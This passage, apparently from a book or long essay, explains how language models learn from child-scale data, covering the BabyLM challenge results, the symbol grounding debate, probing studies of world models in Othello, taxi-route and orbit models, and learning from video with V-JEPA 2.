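The corpus is closer to a child's experience in size than in content, since it includes encyclopaedia text, which toddlers don't read. It also contained a higher proportion of toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train some larger models. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a cleaned version for the fourth round.

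The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not. An invented pair of this kind is

- The boys who know Ann are asleep.
- The boys who know Ann is asleep.

A model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. The word just before the verb is singular, so a model that uses only neighbouring words will tend to fail. Random guessing would pass 50 per cent of the time.

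For world knowledge, the organisers have since 2024 used a test that Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*. It has 4,374 items in 11 areas, from social interactions to spatial relations. The model sees one statement after two different contexts, only one of which makes it plausible. An invented item might use the statement "The bus is in front of Lena" and these contexts:

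- The bus is behind Lena. Lena turns around.
- The bus is in front of Lena. Lena turns around.

The model should assign the statement a higher probability after the first context. All the sentences are grammatical, so grammar doesn't help, and a model that simply predicts repeated words will choose the second context. Random guessing would again score 50 per cent.

A third set of tasks, GLUE, includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the organisers put these questions directly to their baseline models, the models did no better than chance, so entrants fine-tune a model on examples of each task before testing it. GLUE scores therefore reflect this extra training as well as the original corpus. The models may have failed the direct questions because the corpus is too small. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence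 that the circuits a network needs for in-context learning form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

In the first round, the organisers also removed any test item with a word that appeared less than twice in the smaller corpus. This is reasonable in a test of grammar, because nobody can judge a sentence full of unknown words, but it hides most of the advantage a model gets from training on a wider range of text.

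### The winners

In the first round, 31 teams submitted 162 models. ELC-BERT, a model by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both main tracks. Like BERT, it learns by filling gaps in text. Its network was based on LTG-BERT, which combines several known refinements of the transformer. Charpentier and Samuel added one change, which lets each layer use a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers.

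| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 78% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% |

On grammar, the small model matched one trained on more than ten thousand times as much text. The best entry in the round scored only about three points below people. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* acknowledges the worry that BLiMP, the grammar test, may not capture human competence, but argues that the high scores reflect real grammatical generalisations because the test is modelled on the sentence pairs linguists use to study people's grammar.

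In 2024 Charpentier and Samuel won again with GPT-BERT, which trains one network on both next-word prediction, as in GPT, and gap-filling, as in BERT. BERT normally predicts a missing word at the gap itself, while GPT predicts each word from the position before it. *GPT or BERT* (2024) shifts BERT's predictions one position earlier to match GPT's, so the network doesn't need to be redesigned. The combination probably helps because next-word prediction trains the network at every position, while gap-filling trains it at fewer positions but lets it use the context on both sides.

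Much of GPT-BERT's lead seems to come from the underlying network, which it also took from LTG-BERT, and from careful choice of training settings, rather than from the mixture of training tasks. For the 2025 round, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT with three different balances between the two training tasks, from about 94 per cent next-word prediction to about 94 per cent gap-filling. The balance hardly mattered. Scored as gap-fillers, the three versions averaged 62.0, 62.7 and 63.0 on the language tasks, while a plain GPT-2 trained on the same corpus averaged 55.4.

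No entry in the 2025 Strict track beat the GPT-BERT baseline. The winning entry, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4. In the Strict-Small track, the winner beat the baselines by 58.3 to 57.3. Its training method selected words to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict. Different entries won the prizes that the organisers gave that year for resembling people, for instance in assigning low probability to the words that slow human readers down.

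The best score with 100 million words was thus less than five points above the best with 10 million. A separate contest for Chinese, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), attracted 18 teams. Its top two systems also used BERT-style networks, although a GPT-style model came third.

Results from the fourth BabyLM round should follow soon, since its workshop is in Budapest in late October 2026. The round adds a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total.

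### Teaching the model as one teaches a child

Many entrants have borrowed ideas from childhood, with little success. The most popular is a curriculum, in which the model starts with easy text and moves on to harder material. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried one in 2023. They ranked sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and some gradually enlarged the model's vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team won a prize for testing a wide range of curricula with careful controls and showing that none helped consistently. Curricula were again the most common approach in 2025, but the best systems, as before, changed the network or the training task instead.

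Child-directed speech hasn't proved especially good training text either. Parents often say nearly the same thing several times in a row, as in "Where's the ball? Can you see the ball? Get the ball!" Akari Haga and colleagues added artificial sequences like this to a corpus for the 2024 round. The additions improved scores on grammar and GLUE but not on EWoK. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained on dialogue and then fine-tuned in several ways. The best version scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, against 72 for the baseline in its track. Conversation may be too repetitive and fragmentary to teach the constructions BLiMP tests, many of which are more common in writing.

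In 2025 BabyLM opened an interaction track to test whether models, like children, learn better when someone responds to them. The winning model wrote story endings, which a teacher model, Llama, marked for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above its baseline and well below GPT-BERT, which trained without interaction. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in this track outperformed those in the Strict track. However, a mark out of ten is much less informative than a parent's response. The teacher had also been trained on trillions of tokens, so even a better result wouldn't have shown that a child's amount of data is enough.

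### Much grammar, little knowledge

According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), GPT-BERT scored 86.1 per cent on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and 58.4 per cent on EWoK, a test of world knowledge. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test, so the model covered 72 per cent of the distance between guessing and a perfect score in grammar, but only 17 per cent in world knowledge. Most other entries scored close to chance on EWoK.

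The exact EWoK figures may be unreliable, because the organisers reported a fault in their scoring that year. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary measure because its results appear noisier than those of other tests. A difference of two points between entries may therefore be noise, but noise can't easily explain why nearly all entries score near 50 per cent. The pattern recurred in the 2025 round, when the best models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but EWoK scores remained in the fifties or below.

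The most likely explanation is how often examples of each appear in the text. Almost every English sentence with a verb illustrates agreement or word order, so 100 million words contain millions of examples of the main rules. But hardly anyone writes that a bus behind you is in front of you once you turn round, because writers leave out what every reader knows, as Lenat had seen with Cyc.

Particular facts are even harder to learn from such a corpus. To reach the roughly 110 mentions that the best small model trained on Wikipedia needed, a fact would have to come up once every 900,000 words. A few very common facts would come up that often, but the capital of Uganda almost certainly wouldn't. Training on the corpus ten times probably wouldn't help much, because the wording would stay the same, as it did in the first set of invented biographies. BabyLM doesn't test knowledge of capitals or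 dates, so this is an estimate.

A shortage of text isn't the whole reason for low EWoK scores. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained on vastly more text than any BabyLM entry. Every model did worse than people, and performance varied widely between areas of knowledge. Models released since the 2024 test may have caught up, but some everyday knowledge is evidently hard to extract even from a great deal of writing.

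Raha Askari and colleagues tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant and saying enough. Models trained on more text did better, but those trained on 100 million words fell well short of children. This is one of the few studies to compare models directly with children on the same ability, and children practise this one with other people all day.

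### Reading the same words 450 times

ELC-BERT won, but it was exposed to far more language than a child is. It trained on the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times, and on the smaller one more than 2,000 times. The 450 passes over the larger corpus come to 45 billion words. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years would need nearly 6,000 years to hear that many. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, which also favoured teams with more chips.

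From 2025, a model could therefore read at most a billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats. That allows ten passes through each track's standard corpus. Ten passes is still more repetition than a child gets, but much less than 450. The rules don't limit how much computation a network does on each word, partly because the organisers thought entries were unlikely to use more than a child's brain has available.

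The early winners had no unfair advantage if they are judged by sample efficiency, which ignores computation. ELC-BERT did learn good grammar from 100 million words. The objection is stronger if the question is whether a child could learn the same way. When the organisers first allowed repeated passes over the text, they noted that people replay memories, but nobody rehearses every sentence of their childhood hundreds of times. *Wilcox and colleagues (2025)*, who organised the competition, conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from human-scale data, but not yet in a cognitively plausible way.

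The 2025 results weaken the objection for grammar. Some models made at most ten passes over the training data and did about as well on BLiMP as a large Llama, so hundreds of passes evidently aren't necessary for good grammar. Among Strict and Strict-Small entries, the link between computation and score also largely disappeared. The objection matters little for world knowledge, because the 2024 entries scored close to chance even with unlimited passes.

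### A child's sights and sounds

A child hears "ball" while looking at one, which no text-only model can do. BabyLM tried to address this with a track whose corpus was half ordinary text and half captions paired with 2.9 million images. No entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024. The only entry in 2025 averaged 26.7 on the tasks with pictures, against 49.7 for the better baseline, and the organisers then dropped the track. The track's design may partly explain these results. Entrants received images already converted into numbers by another network and couldn't easily train the vision part themselves. Captions also replaced 50 million words of speech and stories.

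Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees and hears. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used recordings from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video with speech. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't.

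To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's recordings, one of which showed the object. Across 22 words, it chose the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It started with no built-in knowledge of objects or words, and its 61 hours of recordings covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. A simple rule of associating what is seen with what is said at the same time can therefore be enough to learn some common nouns.

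The result is narrow. The model received typed words, so it never had to pick them out of a stream of sound. The test covered only the names of visible things, not verbs, grammar or what happens when a ball is dropped. The model was right only about 35 per cent of the time on clean pictures of objects it hadn't seen, covering 64 words. The study showed that the data contained the information to be learned, but not that children learn it in this way.

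Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) attempted the same thing in *EgoBabyVLM*, on a larger scale and with a harder test. They trained two kinds of model from scratch on BabyView, which contains 863 hours of video from cameras worn by 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. CLIP+ matches frames with utterances much as Vong's model did, while LLaVA learns to produce the words that go with an image. They also trained the same designs on three other datasets of similar size, one of video from adults' head cameras, one of instructional videos and one of captioned photographs.

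The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, and guessing would score 50 per cent. A program picks both common and rare words from each model's own training vocabulary, so no model is tested on a word missing from its training data.

The team also measured how closely the words in each set matched the pictures. An existing network scored the similarity of each utterance to the image from the same moment, then to a randomly chosen image. If P is the spread of scores for the true pairs and Q the spread for the random ones, the alignment is

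A = JSD(P ‖ Q)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two spreads are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

| Training data | Alignment | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.06 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.04 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.42 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.97 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Models trained on recordings of what infants see and hear did little better than guessing. In ordinary family life, what people say rarely describes what is in front of the child at that moment. For example, a parent might say "we'll see Grandma later" while the camera is pointed at a spoon.

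Lin and colleagues argue that poor alignment causes the failure, and they tested this by shuffling the captions of more and more photographs. The CLIP+ score fell from 66.5 per cent to 61.2 when they shuffled three quarters of the captions, and to chance when they shuffled all of them. Alignment clearly matters, but other things seem to matter too. With only a quarter of the pairs intact, A can't exceed about 0.14, even if true pairs never look like random ones. That is well below the 0.42 of instructional videos, yet CLIP+ learned more from the shuffled photographs. Clear, well-framed pictures probably help too, and a camera on a crawling baby captures few of them.

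Models did learn some language from the same recordings. A BERT trained only on the transcripts scored 72 per cent on tests of grammar and word meaning, where guessing gives 50. Training it jointly with the video lowered its score to 71, and the score of the GPT-2 used in LLaVA fell from 59 to 55. With these methods, there was no sign that seeing things helps a learner with language, though researchers have often supposed that it does.

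Infants learn from input much like this, so they must learn differently from the model. Lin and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a better model might follow a speaker's gaze or pointing finger, connect words with things seen a little earlier or later, and link language to actions and their effects. The data may also be part of the problem. The 863 hours are only about a twentieth of the 16,000 that LeCun counted for a four-year-old, and they are split among 31 children, so the model may have less chance than a single child to hear "cup" at breakfast and see the same cup again at lunch.

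## What reading teaches about the physical world

A child connects the word "cup" with cups she has seen, held and dropped, but a model trained only on text can connect it only with other words. Some researchers conclude from this that such a model can't understand the word at all, however much text it's given.

### The argument that text is not enough

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its best-known form in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Imagine someone who speaks no Chinese trying to learn the language from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters she can't read, and she could go on looking them up for ever without finding out that one of them means "horse". As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains, Harnad thought that classical AI programs were in the same position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

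- Such a program can explain a symbol only with other symbols.
- Symbols that lead only to other symbols never reach the things they stand for.
- Some symbols must therefore connect with the world in another way, or else all the meaning comes from the people who read the output.

In the second case, Harnad called the meaning "parasitic" on what is in people's heads. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares this case to a book, whose words mean nothing to the book itself.

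According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed that the senses need to ground only a basic set of symbols, and that speakers can form the rest of the language by combining them. In his example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse", and will recognise the first one she meets. If he was right, text can teach most of what people know once a small vocabulary is grounded. He was criticising only programs like Cyc, and he hoped that combining them with neural networks would solve the grounding problem.

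In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar argument about language models. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things speakers intend to convey with them. Understanding an expression is recovering the intention behind it. A language model's training data contains only E. They argue that E alone doesn't carry enough information to work out M, and conclude that a model trained only on form can't learn meaning, even in principle.

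They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus cannot give any useful help.

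Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Within a few years, text-only models could give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model trained on the web learns from many accounts of bear attacks and makeshift weapons. The story is therefore better evidence of the limits of the messages on one cable than of the limits of text in general. Bender and Koller could still reply that giving good advice isn't the same as understanding, because the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

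Bender and Koller give another, more precise example using computer programs, whose meaning can be defined as the outputs they produce from given inputs. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever receiving the results of running it, and argue that it couldn't learn what the programs do. They concede that this code includes unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a particular input. A learner that could recognise these tests would have some access to meaning, but they count that as grounding that the developer has added. However, ordinary writing contains a lot of similar material, such as exam questions with answers and reports of what happened when someone mixed two chemicals. A model that predicts the next word has to predict those results too, without anyone pointing them out.

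### What text keeps of the world

The main reply to both arguments is that the world influenced what people wrote, so text isn't an arbitrary pattern. Suppose a corpus gives the distance between every pair of 50 towns, which makes 1,225 distances. A map of the towns needs two coordinates for each, or 100 numbers, but three of those only fix where the map sits on the page and which way it is turned. The other 97 have to match all 1,225 distances, and only one map does, apart from its mirror image. A reader who had never travelled could draw that map and use it to correct a distance that a writer had got wrong.

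The reader still wouldn't know what a town is like, or even that the dots stand for places. The reply leaves this part of Harnad's problem unsolved, because the structure of the text can show how things are related without showing what they are.

A different reply is that words can refer to things the speaker couldn't identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he had learned the word from other English speakers and some of them could tell the difference. A model might inherit reference from the writers of its training text in the same way. Bender and Koller's emphasis on intention suggests an objection, since Putnam meant to use the word as other people did, and it is unclear whether a model means anything. But whether it does wouldn't change how well it can explain elm disease. The reply about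 structure is more useful for judging what a machine can learn by reading, because researchers can test it.

### Colour without sight

People born blind show how much language can teach about something a person can't perceive. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people (20 and 35) to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so blind participants should have known it best if they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, and they can't have learned that way. They seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. This works well for texture, because a mammal probably has fur, but it works less well for colour, because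 nothing else about a flamingo implies that it is pink.

Models trained only on text can also learn something about how colours relate, such as that orange lies between red and yellow. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' internal representations of colour words with a standard colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

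The studies measured different things, so they don't show whether a model or a blind person knows more about colour. A model has an advantage with arbitrary facts, since it has probably read that flamingos are pink far more often than a blind person has heard it. A blind person can touch fur and feathers, which makes inferences about texture easier.

### Reading a map or a board out of a network

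Researchers often use a probe to find out what a network represents, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. As the network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that predicts some fact from those numbers. Researchers fit it to examples with known answers and then test it on others.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this to Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places through each model and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. If each row of A holds the activations for one place, and Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, the probe is the set of weights W that minimises

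‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted coordinates. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in its examples. The probe can only multiply and add, so the network must already have computed most of what is needed to locate a place. The predictions put places outside the probe's examples roughly where they belong on a world map, though they were much less accurate within New York City. Similar probes recovered dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

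A successful probe shows that the information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested for both presence and use, with the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line and turn it over. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games written as lists of squares. They gave it no rules and no board, only 60 arbitrary tokens for squares.

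The table shows how often the model's preferred move was illegal, and how often the best probe was wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white.

| Training games | Illegal moves | Probe errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| About 112,000 championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| 20 million random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

Memorising games can't explain the low error rate. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the total, the model still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

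The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour, and let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the network was using the representation.

Simple probes like Gurnee and Tegmark's did badly at first, with errors above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got them to work by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This distinction is more useful than colour to a network that has to predict moves for both players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven models and found that all learned similar features of the board.

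Othello-GPT is good evidence that predicting text can teach a network more than which tokens tend to follow which. It learned a world model, which is an internal representation, usable for prediction, of how something is arranged and how it changes. But it needed a great deal of data for a game whose rules fit on a page. After training on 112,000 championship games, far more than most players see in a lifetime, it still made illegal moves about one time in twenty.

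### A street map from taxi routes

Choosing legal moves is a weak test of whether a program has learned about the state of a game board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

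The team looked for the same weakness in models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey became a line of text with the starting point, the destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street between them. One model learned from the shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points. A second learned from shortest paths on maps whose street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third learned from random walks through the streets.

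All three models gave good directions. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes followed real streets, and the one trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

The team then took two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same final destination. The same turns are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. In a related test, the routes ended in different places, and the model had to accept continuations that were possible from one place but not the other. Finally, the team forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

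| Training routes | Training tokens | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 1.7 billion | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 50% | 100% | about 100% |

Even the model trained on random walks produced valid routes only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

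The team also had an algorithm draw the map implied by 6,400 of that model's routes. The algorithm used real streets where it could and added false ones only when a route wouldn't fit otherwise. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed bridges to pass over others. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

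### Lost with a good map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found a far better map than its routes had suggested. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could use the activations to tell, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, when the taxi was there. They also edited the activations to represent a different intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn for that intersection, which it never did without the edit.

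The model also represents how streets connect. When Beckmann and colleagues activated the representation of an intersection and gave the model a turn to make, the representation of the correct next intersection usually strengthened the most. A separate part of the activations represents the direction to the destination. Disabling it left the turns legal but made it much harder for the model to reach distant places.

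They traced the failures to the way the model keeps track of its position. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, where the representations overlap. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so many of these mix-ups are harmless. The risk is greatest late in a long journey that is still far from its destination. Such journeys were rare in training, where rides started about 9 moves from the goal, while the test routes typically started 32 moves away.

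When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had already suspected that the original test did not separate a bad map from poor long-distance planning, so they chose test journeys that required no more planning than the training routes. They also found that adding layers helped substantially, but widening the network hardly did. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a narrow network with 48 layers, much smaller than the original model, kept 96.7 per cent of its rides on real streets.

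This answer is convincing for the model trained on random walks, but not for the other two. The same method could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in those models, although one of them gave the best directions. A model, like a driver who knows the usual routes, can do well without knowing the city's layout.

The amount of text can't fully explain the difference. The model trained on altered street lengths had 14 times as many tokens as the one trained on true shortest paths, and a larger network, but its map was hardly any better. Random walks differ because they enter streets from every direction, including by turns no sensible driver would make. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello model trained on random games usually recognised when two openings led to the same board, while the one trained on championship games usually didn't, though it had also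 seen far fewer games.

Most writing on the Internet resembles the sensible routes, because it leaves out what readers take for granted. A model trained on it can learn to write well about ordinary situations and still have gaps that appear only in unusual ones. Random exploration avoids this but needs a lot of data. The random walks contain 4.7 billion tokens, nearly half a million for each stretch of street.

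### Planets without gravity

The paths of planets make a harder test, because a good prediction doesn't require knowing what causes the motion. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

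F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the true positions, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

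Next they fine-tuned the network to give the force on each planet, supplying the true force at only 1 per cent of the points. A network that had learned Newton's law should be able to fill in the rest from so few examples, but this network's answers were poor. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. They did this for five separate samples and got five different laws, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When the program used answers from another network, which received the masses, distances and velocities directly, it found the correct formula every time.

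That comparison favours the second network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. Positions alone therefore provide very little information about the planet's mass, but the force is proportional to it. In principle, the mass could be calculated from the planet's pull on its sun, but the researchers rounded positions to steps of about 2 million kilometres, and a planet like Jupiter shifts a star like the Sun by less than half of that. Missing information about mass doesn't explain everything, though, because three of the five laws didn't include distance.

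In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more interesting explanation. They first fixed how positions were given to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given each step an arbitrary token, so the original network had to learn from data which steps were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the training inputs, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes.

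They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and used probes to look for two kinds of quantity. The table gives R², the share of each quantity's variation that a probe accounted for, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Newton's force | Shape of Kepler's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network with a long record of the orbit fits an ellipse to it, as Kepler did, and continues the curve. A network with only two positions can't do that, so it works out the force. The ellipse gave better predictions because a few errors matter less when the network has many points to fit. A network that learned the ellipse had therefore found the better method for its developers' task.

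Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and the one before it. Someone studying an unknown law wouldn't know how many positions to use. The pull on their simulated planets also depended only on distance, so the network never had to account for differences in mass. The results show that a transformer can represent the force under the right conditions, but not that it would discover an unfamiliar law.

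The orbits also show a limit to Gwern's argument that better prediction must eventually come from understanding. On a narrow task, a learner can predict almost perfectly before it has any reason to find the cause. A language model has an advantage over the orbit network because thousands of textbooks state Newton's law and work through problems with it. Reading can supply an explanation that raw observations don't reveal, provided somebody has already found it and written it down.

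### Learning by watching

LeCun, who thinks people learn mostly by observing and acting, has proposed a way for machines to learn from video. Predicting video is harder than predicting text in that a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame. Much of a frame is also impossible to predict. When someone walks past a tree, a viewer can tell where the person will be a second later but not how each leaf will move. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details like the leaves.

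LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and another part of the system predicts the numbers for a missing piece of the video instead of its pixels. The encoder can then drop details that nobody could predict. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from generating the future to predicting its relevant parts.

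Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built the largest version described here, with LeCun as one of the team. They hid parts of each clip and trained the system to minimise

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with parts missing, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, and P predicts the encoding of the missing parts. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The prediction would always be right if the encoder simply gave the same numbers for every video. To prevent this, the targets come from E′, a copy of the encoder that follows it slowly and that training doesn't adjust directly.

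The training data included more than a million hours of Internet video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The encoder then did well at recognising movements, with 77.3 per cent accuracy on a test called Something-Something v2. But increasing the training data from 2 million clips to 22 million raised average accuracy on six tests by only one percentage point, less than the gain from making the network about three times as large.

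Watching video doesn't show a machine what its own actions would do, so the team kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned to estimate the encoding of the next frame after a given movement. Nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had succeeded.

The researchers give the robot a picture of the desired result. The system considers many possible series of movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and picks the one that ends closest to the picture's encoding. It makes the first movement, observes the result and plans again. The team tried this in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. The arm reached within 4 centimetres of its target in the examples they show, and Meta reported that it successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar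 objects 65 to 80 per cent of the time.

Sixty-two hours is very little compared with the data behind most robots. The team's own system used about 23,000 recorded robot movements, while Octo, the system they compared it with, had learned from more than a million before the team trained it further. But the low figure depends on the earlier training on a million hours of video. In the terms used earlier, a rich prior P reduced n. The tasks were also simple. The arm worked at a table, and for picking up and placing an object, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. Each task had only ten trials, so one more success would raise a score by ten percentage points.

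### Where seeing still isn't enough

Adding sight to a language model doesn't automatically give it a reliable grasp of what it sees. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters and tested it on MVP, which uses pairs of almost identical videos. The same question has a different answer for each video, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so it is hard to succeed by guessing from what usually happens. Their system scored 44.5 per cent, the best result for a model of its size at the time. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and people score above 90. The system scored 40.3 per cent on TOMATO, another test of reasoning about events in video.

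MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a 2024 event at which the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum showed an AI system the word "uncertainty", distorted in the way websites use to keep out bots. The system read it as "CAPTCHA", the name for such puzzles, and reported high confidence. It had apparently relied on what usually accompanies such an image instead of the letters in it. A single failure from 2024 is weak evidence about the best models of 2026, but MVP was designed to catch the same kind of mistake.

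Tenenbaum and his colleague Jacob Andreas think developers have the order of learning wrong. Infants begin with some ability to reason about objects and people and learn language afterwards, while a language model starts with adults' writing. A group at MIT tried the infants' order in a competition to build machines with an infant's common sense. Its program interpreted what other agents did by assuming that they had goals and planned how to reach them. As with the program that learned Atari-style games, the designers supplied the useful assumptions, rather than having the program learn them from video. The program succeeded on 98 per cent of the tasks, which followed milestones in infant development.

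## How quickly trained models learn something new

A developer pays for pretraining on trillions of tokens only once per model. That expense would matter much less if the trained model could then learn new things as quickly as a person does. How quickly it can do so depends largely on whether the new material stays in the model's input or has to change its parameters.

Learning from the input is much faster. Suppose someone invents an operation called "tamo" and types two solved cases and a question:

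- tamo 3 5 = 11
- tamo 2 4 = 8
- tamo 6 1 = ?

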